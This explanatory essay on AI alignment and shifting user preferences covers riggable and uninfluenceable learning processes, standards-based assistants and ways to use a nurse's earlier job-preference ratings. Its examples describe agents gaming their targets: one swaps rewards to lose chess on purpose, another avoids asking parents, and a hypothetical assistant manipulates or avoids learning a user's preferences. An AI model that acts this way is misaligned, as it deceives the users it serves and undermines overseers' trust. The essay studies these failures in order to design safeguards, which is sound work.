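An unriggable learning process can still be manipulated. Suppose an agent is about to play chess, and a coin toss decides whether it plays white or black. Normally it gets a point if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards so that it gets the point if the other side wins. The chance that it ends up with a reward for a white victory is 50% whether it swaps or not, so the process is unriggable. But the agent gains by swapping, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

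The researchers therefore define a stronger condition. A process is uninfluenceable if the target depends only on facts that the learner can't affect. The learner's actions may then reveal the target but can't change it. For instance, if the child's parents are certain to agree, asking either one reveals an answer that was already settled.

They tested the difference in a small simulated grid containing two parents, money for a banker and a stethoscope for a doctor. In one version, both parents would say "doctor" if asked, and the agent knew it. An agent with a riggable process avoided both parents, because its target stayed an even mix of the two careers until it asked. It took the money and scored 4.9 points by that target, but −0.1 by the correct one. An agent with an uninfluenceable process went straight to the stethoscope and scored 0.9. Similarly, an assistant with a riggable process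 might gain by not asking Marta how many hours she wants to work, if her answer would make suitable jobs harder to find.

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the solution with an envelope. A system told to maximise the reward function that someone wrote and sealed in the envelope an hour ago has an uninfluenceable target. If it is told instead to maximise whatever the envelope will contain an hour from now, it can write the reward function itself. The target is again uninfluenceable if the system must maximise what the envelope would have contained in an hour had nobody switched the system on, because nothing it writes changes what would have been there.

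A system told to aim at the preferences a person recorded before exposure can't gain by changing that person's mind, as long as it follows that instruction, because the record already exists. This is an advantage of old records over fresh ones. A no-system baseline has the same advantage in theory, but someone has to estimate what the person would have preferred without the system.

However, the condition protects only the target, not the person. Derek's ambition is in the envelope, and he ends up a miserable poet. An envelope that Bob sealed after another platform had converted him also meets the condition. Armstrong and colleagues also conclude that a learning process people can modify while it is running will almost certainly be riggable. A fully protected target would therefore stop Marta from telling the assistant that she has changed her mind, which makes it unsuitable for most assistants.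 It is safer to seal the record so that the assistant can't alter it, let Marta's present instructions guide the assistant, and use the record to check on both.

### Standards for an assistant instead of a target

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that designers of general assistants should not look for the right set of preferences at all. They hold that people construct their preferences from more basic values and reasons. If Marta's preference changes because she learns about a pension, an assistant could aim at what she would want if she were well informed. But if she comes to care more about money, or deliberately takes up a new way of life, neither her old preference nor her new one is better informed.

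In such cases, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see problems with every target. An assistant that serves current preferences may gain by manipulating them. One that combines preferences from different times needs weights for past, present and future selves, and choosing them was also the difficulty with Pettigrew's vote. They add that combining preferences this way treats a person as a series of moments, when in practice she has to live one life.

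They propose to judge an assistant by the standards of its role, much as people judge a human assistant, and to have everyone with a stake in the system negotiate those standards. Preferences would still guide narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people readily trade price against quality. Some training already uses standards a little like this. When raters judge how well an answer follows the instructions, they apply a standard to one task rather than decide what would be good for the user's life.

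The standards for an assistant that gives career advice might forbid hidden fees and require it to mention the commute along with the salary, and to help with a lawful application whichever job the user prefers. Marta's assistant could follow these standards without anyone deciding whether her 8 or her 4 was authentic. A breach would also be easier to prove than an induced preference, because an investigator can find a secret commission without knowing what she would otherwise have wanted.

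One objection is that the people who negotiate the standards may have been influenced too. If most of them have used the same assistant for ten years, their agreement could have the same fault as Bob's late record. Defenders can reply that a system would have to sway many people with conflicting interests, which is harder than swaying one. That offers some protection against an assistant with a small market share, but much less against one that nearly everybody uses.

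It is also unclear how far standards avoid the choice between earlier and later preferences. "Respect the user's autonomy" doesn't settle whether an assistant should obey what Ines wrote in January or what she asks for in June. But a more specific standard could require the pause and the disclosure that Ines's case needed. That would give her earlier instruction some force without making it permanent, which neither "follow the first preference" nor "follow the latest" would do.

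A third difficulty is how to train a system to follow such standards. Kanwal and Tran raise this about a related proposal, full-stack alignment, which describes values at the levels of technology, organisations and institutions. They complain that it specifies what coherence between these levels should look like but not how to produce it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues do suggest some methods. For example, programs that apply formal rules of argument could start from a set of human judgments, work out which other judgments are consistent with them, and turn the results into training data. They present this as a research direction, and someone would still have to choose the initial judgments.

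### Four uses for Marta's first answer

Suppose Marta gives her assistant her two panel answers, an 8 and a later 4, and asks it for five job adverts every Sunday. Its designers could treat the 8 as a fixed target, as one input among others, as an alarm, or as evidence to show her.

With a fixed target, the assistant chooses adverts as though Marta still rated short hours at 8. That protects her if a recruitment agency secretly paid for the change in her rating. But if she wanted short hours only because of her daughter's exams, she will keep getting the wrong adverts however often she complains. The likely error is to enforce a preference she no longer has. A fixed target is easier to defend for an instruction like the one Ines gave.

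Treating the 8 as one input is less rigid. If the assistant weighted the 8 and the 4 equally, it would act as though Marta rated short hours at 6. Keswani and colleagues raise averaging as one possible response to unstable preferences, and say the right response depends on whether the change is arbitrary or reflects new values. If Marta's preference never changed and both answers were noisy, 6 is a better estimate than either. If she changed her mind, 6 matches neither her old preference nor her new one, and she may get adverts for jobs with middling hours and middling pay that she never wanted. Averaging also reduces the gain from manipulation without removing it. If the assistant talked her down from 4 to 0, its target would fall from 6 to 4.

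If Marta's first rating of 8 were used as an alarm, it would have no effect on the adverts. The assistant would follow her present rating, but a large enough difference between the two ratings would prompt a review by someone independent of the developer. Marta's fall of 4 points would prompt one, since it exceeds the threshold of 2.7 calculated earlier. The reviewer could check whether anyone had paid to influence the adverts, what the assistant had told her, and whether similar nurses without an assistant had changed too.

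Most alarms would probably be false. Suppose an assistant has lowered the ratings of 100 users out of 1,000 by one point, and nobody else's preference has changed. At the same threshold, about 11 of those 100 users would set off the alarm, along with about 45 of the other 900. Four out of five reviews would find nothing, and 89 affected users would never get a review. The influence budget that Kanwal and Tran propose could reduce false alarms caused by ordinary life events. If its baseline forecast for Marta was 5, only one point of her fall would count. An alarm based only on her old answers would also miss a preference that the assistant had kept from changing, though an accurate forecast might catch it.

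The last option is to show Marta her earlier answer, along with any reason she gave, before she makes a major decision. If the reason was her daughter's exams, she will see that it no longer applies. If it was that long shifts made her ill, the reminder may be valuable, because people tend to remember their past views as more like their present ones than they were. She can then keep her new preference, return to the old one or take another week to think, so an outdated record does little harm.

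People are likely to expect too much of the reminder. Marta may explain away a good reason, or give an old number too much weight because it appears on an official-looking screen. The assistant could also influence her by choosing when to show the reminder. Designers could reduce that risk by fixing the timing in advance and showing her original words instead of the assistant's summary.

For Marta, the best default is to show her the record before she signs a contract and to keep the alarm running in the background. She is the person most likely to know whether her reasons still apply, but she can't be expected to notice a hidden commission. A reminder alone would help Bob even less. If he saw his old answers, he would probably say he used to be naive, so somebody would also have to look at what the platform had been showing him.
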